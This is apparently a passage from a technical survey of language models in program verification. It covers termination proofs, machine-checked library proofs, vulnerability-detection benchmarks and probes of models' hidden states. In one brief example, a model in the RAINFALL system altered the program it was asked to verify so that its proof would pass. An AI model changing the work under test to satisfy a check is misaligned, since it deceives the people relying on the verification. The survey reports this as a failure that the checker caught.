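The usual way to prove that a loop stops is to find a ranking function, which assigns each program state a whole number that is never negative when an iteration begins and that gets smaller with every iteration. A whole number cannot keep shrinking without dropping below zero, so the loop must end. The ten-billion-step loop from the previous section has a simple ranking function, 10,000,000,000 − `i`, even though finding the value the loop computes takes all ten billion steps.

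Other loops need more thought. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this one, in which `x` and `y` can start as any integers and overflow is ignored:

```c
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

The obvious candidate, `x`, fails because `x` grows when `y` is negative. If `x` starts at 3 and `y` at −2, `x` takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0. No other linear function *ax* + *by* + *c* works either. Each iteration lowers it by *ay* − *b*, which is negative for some values of `y` unless *a* is zero. If *a* is zero, the function must fall as `y` grows, so it is already below zero when `y` starts large enough.

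A pair of functions, (−`y`, `x`), does prove termination. While `y` is zero or less, −`y` falls by one per iteration, so this phase must end. From then on `y` is at least 1, and `x` falls with every iteration until the loop stops.

Traditional tools pick a template for the ranking function, such as a linear expression or a pair of them, and solve for the coefficients. They fail if no ranking function for the program fits the template. Every deterministic program that terminates has some ranking function (the number of iterations left is one), but searching through all functions is as hard as the termination problem.

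### Proving that a loop never stops

Here is a loop that can run forever:

```c
int x = read_input();
while (x % 2 == 0) {
    x = x + 2;
}
```

The loop ends at once if the input is odd. If the input is 4, `x` becomes 6, 8, 10 and so on, so the program repeats the same path through the code even though the value of `x` keeps changing. To prove that this path never ends, it is enough to show that some input is even, that an even `x` passes the loop test, and that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. A program counts as non-terminating if it runs forever on at least one input.

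In the competition, a tool submits this argument as a witness. The witness is a graph whose nodes are program states and whose edges are the lines of code that lead from one state to the next, with a cycle for the part that repeats. A separate tool, called a validator, then checks that the program can follow the path in the graph.

### Language models in the 2025 competition

The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) had 2,328 C programs in its 2025 termination category, and Sultan and colleagues gave all of them to five language models. About 66% of the programs terminate. They average some 6,000 tokens, and the longest has nearly 97,000. The scoring is lopsided:

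| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

The largest penalty is for missing an endless loop, because software with one could go into use and hang. These rules make guessing a bad strategy. A contestant that answers "terminates" with probability *p* of being right gains points on average only if 2*p* exceeds 32(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 94%. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same if the witness is certain to pass, but it rises to 97.5% if the witness has a 41% chance of passing. A contestant that answered "terminates" for every program would be right about two thirds of the time and would lose nearly 10 points per program on average.

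Each model answered 20 times for each program. Sultan and colleagues scored single answers and also votes of ten answers drawn from the 20. A vote counted as "unknown" unless all ten answers agreed. The maximum score, with the competition's four subcategories weighted equally, was 4,079.

| System | Single answer | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | – |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | – |
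| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked behind only PROTON, the winning tool. With single answers, both also ranked behind UAutomizer. The comparison does not account for computing power. The tools ran for at most 15 minutes on four processor cores, while each vote took ten runs of a large model.

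Voting helped because it made the models abstain when they were likely to be wrong. Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points by abstaining on 23% of the programs, while GPT-5, which was more consistent, abstained on 3%. Anyone can measure how much a model's answers disagree without access to its internals, so a termination probe would be worth building only if it did better than that measure.

### Right answers without valid witnesses

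More than three quarters of the available points were for correct "terminates" answers, which required no proof. The models did much worse on "does not terminate" answers, which required a proof called a witness. GPT-5's witness was valid for 41.4% of its correct non-termination answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's for 40.7%. The other three models scored between 25% and 31%. Formatting errors explain little of this, since GPT-5 made none and most of the failed witnesses were well-formed graphs that the validator rejected because of their content. Sultan and colleagues used only one validator, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so an official entry might have done somewhat better.

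Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler format on 40 short non-terminating programs, asking the models for a formula that describes which inputs make the program run forever, such as "`x` is even" for the loop above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right formula 87% of the time and a valid graph for the same programs 80% of the time. On 40 further programs with products and squares in their conditions, it gave the right formula 77% of the time. An automatic solver compared each formula with one that human annotators had written. Without the annotators' answer, someone would still have to prove that the program runs forever on those inputs, so the formula is not a full witness.

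Graphs succeeded about twice as often on these short programs as on the whole collection, which suggests that length is much of the problem. Programs averaged about 4,900 tokens when GPT-5 produced a valid witness, and about 10,400 when its verdict was right but its witness failed. Its verdicts also got worse with length. The programs it correctly classified as terminating averaged 4,400 tokens, and those it wrongly classified as terminating averaged 13,500. It made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but it failed on about 15% of programs with several threads. Longer programs tend to be harder in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

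The programs and their labels are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the scores, partly because models did no worse when functions and variables had neutral names. But that check used a different collection, the 230 Python programs from *CWM*, and renaming leaves a program's structure intact. A stronger test would be to rewrite each program without changing its behavior, which they leave to future work.

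All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full test on newer models. The scores therefore probably underestimate what current models can do.

### No published probe for termination

Sultan and colleagues studied the models' answers, not their hidden states. CWM and Qwen3-32B have open weights, so someone could train a probe on their hidden states with the same programs and labels, but no such study seems to exist for these or any other models. The closest work is *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), which trains probes to recover a program's state partway through its execution rather than to predict whether the program ever stops.

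GPT-4o's poor result weakly suggests that a probe on a reading model would also do poorly. GPT-4o was the only model in the test that did not reason at length before answering, so it came closest to a single pass through the layers, which is all a probe on a reading model can use. But GPT-4o is also an older model, so the lack of reasoning may not be the main cause of its low score.

### Why a checked proof changes the problem

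Finding a ranking function or an endless path may take insight, luck or an impractical amount of time, but checking one is mechanical. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always reaches the right verdict, but not one that checks a finished proof. The proof can therefore come from an unreliable source, because a hallucinated proof wastes time but does not produce a false verdict. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models for this reason, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

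The more a proof spells out, the more mechanical the check is. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a proof includes every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules. This check always finishes. A ranking function leaves more work to the checker, which must show that the function's value falls in every iteration the program can reach. That is another question about program behavior, and it is also undecidable in general.

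RAINFALL, the system that Li and colleagues built, combines a language model with a checker of this second kind. The model may add code to a program at four marked places, where it declares variables for the ranking function, saves the old value, computes the new one and asserts that the value has fallen. RAINFALL then makes three checks:

1. The original program is unchanged. In one example, the model had replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, which makes termination easy to prove but for a different program.
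2. The assertions cover everything a ranking function must satisfy. Another attempt left out the requirement that the second number in the pair must fall.
3. UAutomizer, the tool from the competition, proves that the assertions always hold.

When a check fails, the model receives an explanation. For the loop with `x` and `y`, the model at one point proposed (−`y`, `x` − 2). UAutomizer found a counterexample. When both variables start at 1, the loop runs even though both numbers in the pair are already negative. The model then proposed (−`y`, `x`), which passed.

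Li and colleagues tested the system on 358 terminating programs drawn from SV-COMP. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it proved termination for 333 of them, compared with 311 for PROTON 2.1, the winner of the 2026 termination category. Together, the two proved 346. This result is not comparable with GPT-5's score, because every program in the set terminates, so a system could not lose points by missing an endless loop. But each success comes with a proof, unlike the models' "terminates" answers in the earlier test. In three of the nine failures that Li and colleagues examined, the model had found a valid ranking function, but the checker, UAutomizer, needed more than the 60 seconds allowed to confirm it.

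Relying on a machine-checked proof still means trusting the checking software. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in a low-level Lean function for cutting up strings that made a nonsensical proof of the theorem look like a checked one. The kernel's logic was not at fault, and Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Even so, many people can inspect a checker, and the same checker serves for every proof.

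### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, most software had no proofs because they took too much work to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, at about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

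The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into statements to prove. For each test, the statement was that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

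A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs under 64 megabytes, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits. It could easily miss the one length that breaks `save_name`, whereas a proof has to cover that length too.

The proofs are far too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In such cases the proof covers the repaired version, so users have no guarantee until they update.

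### What a proof leaves open

Each guarantee holds within a model of the machine. Here the model assumed a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. This gap may narrow, since *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program under Linux. A library can also have bugs in functions that its fuzz tests never call.

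A deeper limit is that a proof establishes only what its specification states. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. As with the repaired `save_name`, a proof of memory safety does not show that a program does its job. A program with a backdoor that sends passwords to a stranger could also be proved memory-safe.

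Specifications that look complete can also have gaps. *log who watches the watchers* examines a compression library with a Lean-checked theorem that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. On its own, this theorem doesn't require the library to compress anything, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles a damaged or hostile file that the compressor never produced.

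A failed proof attempt does not show whether the program is flawed or the proof is hard to find. Anthropic published the specifications of some targets that Claude could not prove. All 12 of the programs that neither RAINFALL nor PROTON could solve terminate. Even a short program can be as hard to settle as an open problem in mathematics. For example, a loop can try each even number above 2 and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that this loop never stops is equivalent to proving Goldbach's conjecture.

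## Vulnerability benchmarks for analyzers and for models' stated verdicts

Most software has no proof of correctness, so developers rely on warnings from static analyzers and increasingly ask language models whether their code is safe. A probe is worth adding only if it catches flaws that these methods miss, or catches the same flaws with fewer resources. Published error rates for both methods vary widely, and much of the variation comes from differences between the test sets.

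### From a security patch to a labelled function

Finding real flaws by hand is slow, so most test sets start from flaws that have already been fixed. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Researchers collect commits (recorded changes to a codebase) that fixed a security flaw, using sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database. They label the old version of every function each commit changed as vulnerable, and they label the new versions and the functions the commit did not change as safe.

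But a fix often touches functions that had no flaw. If the repair to `save_name` adds a parameter for the buffer's size, every function that calls `save_name` must change to pass the extra argument, and the recipe labels those callers vulnerable too. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of three popular collections. They could confirm a flaw in only 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Knock-on changes like the extra argument accounted for about half of BigVul's wrong labels. Ding and colleagues report even lower shares of correct labels, 25% for BigVul and 24% for Devign. Deciding whether a function was at fault takes judgment, and the two reviewers in the first study initially agreed on only 82% of the functions.

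Wrong labels limit how high an accurate detector can score. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags). If 39% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are right and all its "safe" labels are right, a perfect detector would have 100% precision and 39% recall, giving an F1 of 56%. The best published detector scores 96%. It can do that only by reproducing the label errors, perhaps by learning which kinds of functions patches tend to change.

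Duplicates inflate scores further. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul, and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, have exact copies in the training set. A random split can also put functions from the same commit in both the training and test sets, and a commit often fixes the same mistake in the same way in several places. Functions from one project share names and coding style, so a model may learn which projects have many labelled flaws rather than what a flaw looks like.

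### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid most of these problems. They merged four collections and removed duplicates, including functions that differed only in spacing. They kept a "vulnerable" label only if the function was the only one the commit changed, or if the vulnerability database's description named the function or a file in which it was the only function changed. In hand-checked samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. The oldest 80% of the data is for training and the newest 10% for testing, so a model never trains on data newer than its test data, but the same project can appear in both sets.

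StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. The BigVul-trained model scored only 3.09% on PrimeVul, partly because of distribution shift between the two datasets. Training on PrimeVul raised the score to 18.05%, which is still poor. Flagging every function would score about 5%, since only 695 of the 25,911 test functions are vulnerable. Because vulnerable functions are so rare, accuracy is a misleading measure. The BigVul-trained model classified 97.1% of the PrimeVul test functions correctly, slightly less than the 97.3% it would have reached by calling them all safe.

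Ding and colleagues prefer a measure closer to what a developer would notice. They set the threshold so that at most 0.5% of safe functions raise an alarm, then calculate the share of flaws the detector misses. StarCoder2 missed 89.6% even after training on PrimeVul. On this test set, that means it caught about 72 flaws and raised up to 126 false alarms.

### Two versions, usually one verdict

PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. A detector can get both right, flag both, clear both, or reverse them by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one. Ding and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* repeats it with newer models, on PrimeVul and on a mixed set of 1,000 pairs of C and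 C++ functions, many from PrimeVul.

| Model | Pairs | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | PrimeVul | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | PrimeVul | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Mixed | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
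| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mixed | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | Mixed | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |

The newer models did no better on PrimeVul's own pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 got both versions right in 9% of 200 pairs, GPT-5.2 in 8% and Grok 4.3 in 18%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got both right in 17%.

GPT-4 did better than a coin when reversed pairs are subtracted from correct ones. Someone who flags each function with probability *p*, without reading it, gets both versions in a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%, and reverses them equally often, so a guesser scores zero. GPT-4 scored 4.6 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15.8 and Grok 4.3 scored 21.7. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different verdicts in only about a fifth of the pairs, but it had them the right way round in 90% of those.

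So the models do pick up something about the patch, but their verdicts depend mostly on the text that the two versions share. For 37 of the 68 models in the newer study, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was within the margin of error of zero. F1 doesn't show this, because a model can score well by flagging nearly everything. That is mainly how GPT-5.2 got the highest F1 of the commercial models on the mixed set, 67.2%, when flagging everything would have scored 66.7%. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens gave it more room to reason, but its share of correct pairs rose only from 6.7% to 8.9%, which is within the noise for a sample of 90 pairs.

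Wang and Huang's multi-agent system scored 64% on PrimeVul's pairs, far above the other results the newer study cites. It writes a contract for how the code should behave, then judges the code against it. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in the lack of a specification.

### What a lone function can show

Risse and colleagues found that none of the 151 flaws they had confirmed could be established from the function alone. Nearly always, the flaw depended on which arguments the callers might pass or on what another function did. They also examined 90 functions labeled "safe" and, for 82 of them, thought of a plausible setting in which the function would be vulnerable. `save_name` is like these functions, since the stray write happens only if a caller passes a name of exactly 64 characters. Yet in 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed on machine-learning detectors, the task was to decide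 whether a single function was vulnerable.

Their standard is strict, because a careful reviewer would want the `>` in `save_name` fixed even if no caller currently passes 64 characters. Missing context is also a weaker excuse for failing on pairs, because both versions have the same callers, so a reader can often tell which is safer without knowing whether an attacker could exploit either. The studies of these pairs did not test human experts on them, so it is unclear how often readers can do this.

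If the functions do not contain enough information to show whether they are vulnerable, detectors must get their high scores by using other patterns in the data. Risse and colleagues trained a classifier only on how many times each word appears in a function. Word counts discard order, so they cannot distinguish a length check before a copy from one after it. The classifier still reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published detector, and 62% on Devign, compared with 68%. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, compared with 48%, so that dataset may have fewer word-count patterns that a detector can exploit.

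This result means that a probe's score on BigVul or Devign gives little information unless a word-count classifier scores much lower on the same split, though it does not prove that larger models use the same shortcuts. Pairs of flawed and patched functions make a better test, but they also allow shortcuts, such as code length. Risse and Böhme had earlier found that leading detectors were barely better than chance at telling a flawed function from its patched version.

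### How often analyzers err

Many static analyzers need code that compiles, which makes them hard to test on collections like PrimeVul. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) provides 250 small C programs that compile, with an average length of 42 lines. For each of 25 types of flaw, six programs have the flaw and four are safe. The table shows some of the results. It counts every false report, so a tool can raise several false alarms on one program.

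| Tool | Kind | Flaws found (of 150) | Safe programs left unflagged (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | formal verifier | 53 | 91 | 32 |
| CBMC | formal verifier | 18 | 100 | 0 |
| CodeQL | analyzer | 45 | 79 | 49 |
| GCC's analyzer | analyzer | 41 | 76 | 93 |
| Clang Analyzer | analyzer | 13 | 99 | 2 |
| Splint | analyzer | 23 | 36 | 1,027 |
| o3-mini | language model | 126 | 60 | 73 |
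| DeepSeek R1 | language model | 148 | 41 | 166 |

The counts are approximate. For o3-mini, the flaws found and the flaws missed add up to 162, although there are only 150 flawed programs.

No analyzer or verifier found much more than a third of the flaws. The two verifiers miss some flaws by design, because they only search a program's possible runs, up to a set depth, for one that breaks a rule, such as a write outside a buffer. A hard-coded password doesn't break that kind of rule. Tools that miss different flaws work well together. On CASTLE's scoring scheme, ESBMC earned 661 points and CodeQL earned 634, but the two combined earned 814. A probe with a mediocre score could also add value if it made mistakes on different programs from the other tools.

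The language models, all from early 2025 or before, did far better on CASTLE than on PrimeVul. Each CASTLE program is complete, so a model can see every caller and every buffer. When Dubniczky and colleagues merged several safe programs into one of more than 400 lines, the models began to raise false alarms, and most could not reliably find one hidden flaw. This test was preliminary, and newer models handle long inputs better.

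An analyzer's error rate also depends heavily on the test set. Semgrep, a widely used analyzer, found 36 of CASTLE's 150 flaws. On the test set in *Sifting the Noise* (2026), it found 90.4% of the flaws but also flagged 74.8% of the harmless cases. Between them, the four analyzers in that study flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless cases (98.3%). Language-model agents that reviewed the alarms cut this rate to 6.3% in one setup. Results on artificial code probably overstate how well analyzers perform, since they tend to find planted flaws well and real ones poorly, according to *SastBench* (2026).

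*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that developers expect a false-alarm rate below 15–20% before they will adopt a tool, and cites evidence that more than 76% of analyzer warnings can be irrelevant to real vulnerabilities. These figures set a low bar for precision, and a probe that cleared it could be useful even if it found only some of the flaws.

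### Rewrites that leave the flaw in place

Renaming `buf` to `data` cannot remove a buffer overflow. If a detector changes its verdict after a rewrite that preserves the program's behaviour, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Researchers can catch such errors without knowing which verdict is right, so these rewrites are an easy way to check whether a detector tracks a semantic property.

Early chat models did badly at detecting vulnerabilities. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models on 228 pieces of code. Renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, could make Google's PaLM2 answer wrongly in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 17%. GPT-4 had done well on the simplest material, judging up to 43 of 48 handwritten programs correctly with the best prompts. Models also often flagged code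 that had already been fixed. In one example, a program built a database query in one function and passed it safely to the database in another. GPT-4 did not follow the data from the first function to the second and reported a nonexistent flaw.

These models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI tools for code, found that renaming lowered the accuracy of every detector it tested. GPT-4o's accuracy changed least, by about 4% on average. Accuracy on the original code had little correlation with robustness to rewrites, so a detector that scores well on a benchmark still needs to be tested on rewritten code. Probes need this test too, and their scores should stay on the same side of the threshold when a rewrite changes only the wording.

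### Flaws with a test attached

Running a flaw is a more reliable way to label it. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,000 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, languages that most earlier collections neglect. Four researchers reduced each patch by hand to the lines needed to remove the flaw. Eight senior experts then reviewed the results and revised 103 of them, so even careful manual work had an error rate of about 10%.

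For 230 of the 1,000 flaws, there is also a test that exploits the vulnerable version and fails to exploit the repaired one. Public exploits existed for 442 flaws, but the team got only 192 of them to work within a limit of two hours each. They wrote another 38 from scratch. The 230 flaws are therefore probably easier to reproduce than typical ones. Their tests confirm that the old code was vulnerable, so nobody has to guess this from a commit.

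PatchEval tests whether models can repair flaws, not whether they can detect them. The best system in 2025 produced patches that stopped the exploit for 61 of the 230 flaws, but eight of those patches broke something else the program was supposed to do, as the repair to `save_name` did when it rejected 64-character names. That left 53 successful repairs. Wei and colleagues also had language models judge the patches by reading them. The models missed even syntax errors, and patches that resembled the official fix often misled them. For a study of probes, the useful part of PatchEval is its pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. Their labels come from running the code, and the patches contain no unrelated edits that a probe could pick up on.

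### Agents that run the code

The models discussed so far read a piece of code and gave a verdict. An agent is a model that can also open files, run commands and act on the results. Given the whole project around `save_name`, an agent could search for callers, find one that accepts names from the network, compile the program with extra memory checks and send it a name of 64 characters. If the program stops with a memory error, the agent has a witness that the function is vulnerable in context. If nothing happens, the agent can drop the suspected vulnerability before a developer has to look at it.

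*CyberGym* (2025) tests this ability on 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. The agent receives the code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. When the benchmark came out in mid-2025, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% with one attempt at each flaw, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 67%.

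CyberGym's agents know roughly what they are looking for, which makes the task easier than searching a codebase without a lead. The flaws are also already public, so the models' training data may include some of them. Neither limitation applies to new flaws, and even the weaker agents of 2025 found 34 unreported ones, along with 18 incomplete patches. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws in both open-source and closed-source software with little human guidance, and in many cases writes working exploits for them. Anthropic kept the model from general release largely for this reason.

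Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Anthropic also tested how well its models could exploit flaws in Firefox 147. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but the test measured only exploitation, because it supplied crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. The newer *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests the full sequence of finding, demonstrating and repairing a flaw, on 920 flaws from 139 projects.

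Rewriting code also makes agents less successful at finding vulnerabilities. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) applies the kinds of changes developers make in ordinary work to whole codebases. Agents' success rates fell by about a third on average. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly two thirds of the original cases but a little over one third of the rewritten ones. Renaming variables alone also hurt its performance, but an agent can undo that by choosing sensible names before it starts. An agent can run the code to check a suspected vulnerability, but it first has to suspect the right place, and that may depend on how the code looks.

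Claude Opus 4.8 judged 9% of the pairs in PrimeVul, a single-function test, correctly, while Opus 4.6, an earlier model, could trigger two thirds of CyberGym's flaws. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and the hint in CyberGym must account for some of the gap. Access to a repository does not guarantee success either. In PatchEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 52 flaws when it saw only the vulnerable functions and some background on the flaw, and 53 as an agent, using about 50 times as many tokens. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three small open models that scanned Python projects one file at a time raised many false alarms and had very low accuracy.

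Still, a model with a whole project and a compiler can read a function's callers and check its suspicions, which function-level benchmarks don't allow. A low score on PrimeVul is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can find flaws under those conditions. Function-level tests are just as narrow for probes. A probe may fail to tell whether a function is vulnerable because the function's text doesn't contain the answer, and so the hidden states don't either. Giving the model the callers before recording its hidden states would be a fairer test, though the probe still could not run anything.

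An agent's advantage is greatest for flaws that cause a crash. For flaws that cause no error, such as a backdoor or a silently dropped name, an agent needs a specification too. Agents are also expensive. The PatchEval agent used about 560,000 tokens per flaw, at a cost of $1.13, and it had been told which functions to look at. A probe needs only one pass over the code, so it could scan every function in a large project and pass the highest-scoring ones to an agent. To be useful for this, it would have to rank functions better than word counts or a lightweight analyzer can, but not better than the agent.

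## Controlled experiments on whether hidden states track program execution

Vulnerability datasets have so many wrong labels that a poor score may come from the data rather than the model or the probe. Researchers who want to know whether hidden states reflect what code does therefore use small programs they can run, so they know the right answer for every line. Few of these programs contain security flaws, but the abilities they test are needed to find the flaw in `save_name`. A model has to carry the limit on `len` from the check to the write and work out that 64 is one too many.

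### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard, reports the founding experiment in this area. It uses Karel, a teaching language from 1970s Stanford in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The grids have 8 by 8 squares, some with obstacles or markers, and the programs use five instructions: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`.

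The training set contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions, each run on five random grids. Each training text gave the five starting grids and the five final grids, followed by the program. A model with 350 million parameters learned from scratch to predict the next token in these texts, which never showed where the robot was partway through a program. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grids.

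Next they recorded the model's hidden states as it wrote each program. After each instruction, they averaged the hidden states over all layers, which gave 1,024 numbers, and ran the unfinished program to find out where the robot was on each grid. They trained probes to predict, from those numbers, the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood directly ahead. Scored by the geometric mean of the three accuracies, a linear probe reached 63.2%, a one-layer neural network 79.1% and a two-layer network 82.3%.

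The probes' scores rose as the model improved. In the second half of training, the linear probe's score accounted for 90% of the variation in how many correct programs the model wrote.

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state after instructions that the model had not written yet. Two instructions ahead, the two-layer probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that is given the exact current state and predicts no change. One instruction ahead, the probe scored 79.2% and the baseline 83.9%. The baseline has an advantage because the probe must also estimate the current state. Still, these results are weak evidence that a model's hidden states reveal code it is about to write.

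### Changing what the instructions mean

A two-layer probe can do some computation itself, so the hidden states might hold only a list of the instructions so far, which the probe has learned to execute. Jin and Rinard tested this possibility by changing what the instructions mean.

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `turnRight`, then `move`. Normally the robot ends up one square to the east, facing east. Under the "flip" rules, left and right are swapped, so it ends up one square to the west, facing west. Under the "adversarial" rules, all five instructions change. `turnRight` now moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left, so it ends up one square to the north, facing west.

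The program text and the model's hidden states are the same in all three cases. Jin and Rinard reran every program under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new outcomes from the old hidden states. If those states hold only a list of instructions, a probe should learn one set of rules about as easily as another. If they hold the robot's position under the original rules, a probe for the new rules has to work from the wrong position and should do worse.

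| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the probes did worse under the new rules, so the hidden states hold more than a list, but it is hard to tell how much more. The networks' accuracy fell by only about two points under the flip rules, but a mirror image is easy to compute from the true position, so the drop might be small even if the model tracked the robot perfectly. The adversarial rules caused a larger drop, but they also make the task harder, because the two marker instructions, which normally don't affect position or direction, now turn the robot. The two-layer network still reached 76.1% on rules the model had never seen, so much of its original 82.3% may come from its own computation.

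The control exposed one false success. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote `pickMarker` nine times in a row regardless of the grids. Probes scored well at that stage because there was almost nothing to predict, and they scored just as well under the flip rules.

These programs have no loops or branches. Each instruction runs once, so executing a few steps answers any question about a run, and nothing about the programs is undecidable. The probes also tracked runs on five known grids, whereas a claim that `save_name` is safe covers every name a caller might pass.

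### Following a value from line to line

Anyone looking for the overflow in `save_name` has to connect the `len` in the check with the `len` in the index. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a bare version of this problem. The model reads assignments like these and has to give the value of `z`:

```python
b = 8
q = b
z = q
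```

Each program had 16 assignments, with chains of up to four steps and other chains as distractions. A model with 37.8 million parameters, trained from scratch on 450,000 of these programs, answered more than 99.9% of the test questions correctly.

The model first learned only to answer with a digit, and was right 12% of the time. Then it learned to pick the number on the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because the generator tended to put the start of a long chain near the top. It learned to follow the chains only much later.

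Wu and colleagues established this by swapping internal values, which tests whether the model uses information and not just whether a probe can read it. They ran a program like the one above and a copy with a different number, say 3, in place of the 8. They then replaced the vector for one token at one layer in the original run with the matching vector from the copy's run. If the model now answered 3, that vector was carrying the value. By repeating this across tokens and layers, they traced the value from the `8` to the `b` on the second line, then to the `q` on the third, and finally to the question, with particular attention heads carrying it at each step.

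But the finished model still used the shortcut it had learned early in training. When the number was on the first line and the chain had several steps, the model copied the number to the end of the text in an early layer. It followed the chain only when the shortcut would have failed. So a model can score almost perfectly on a test while getting many of its answers from a quirk in how the researchers generated the programs. A probe trained on the model's hidden states could easily pick up the same quirk.

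### Values the code has to compute

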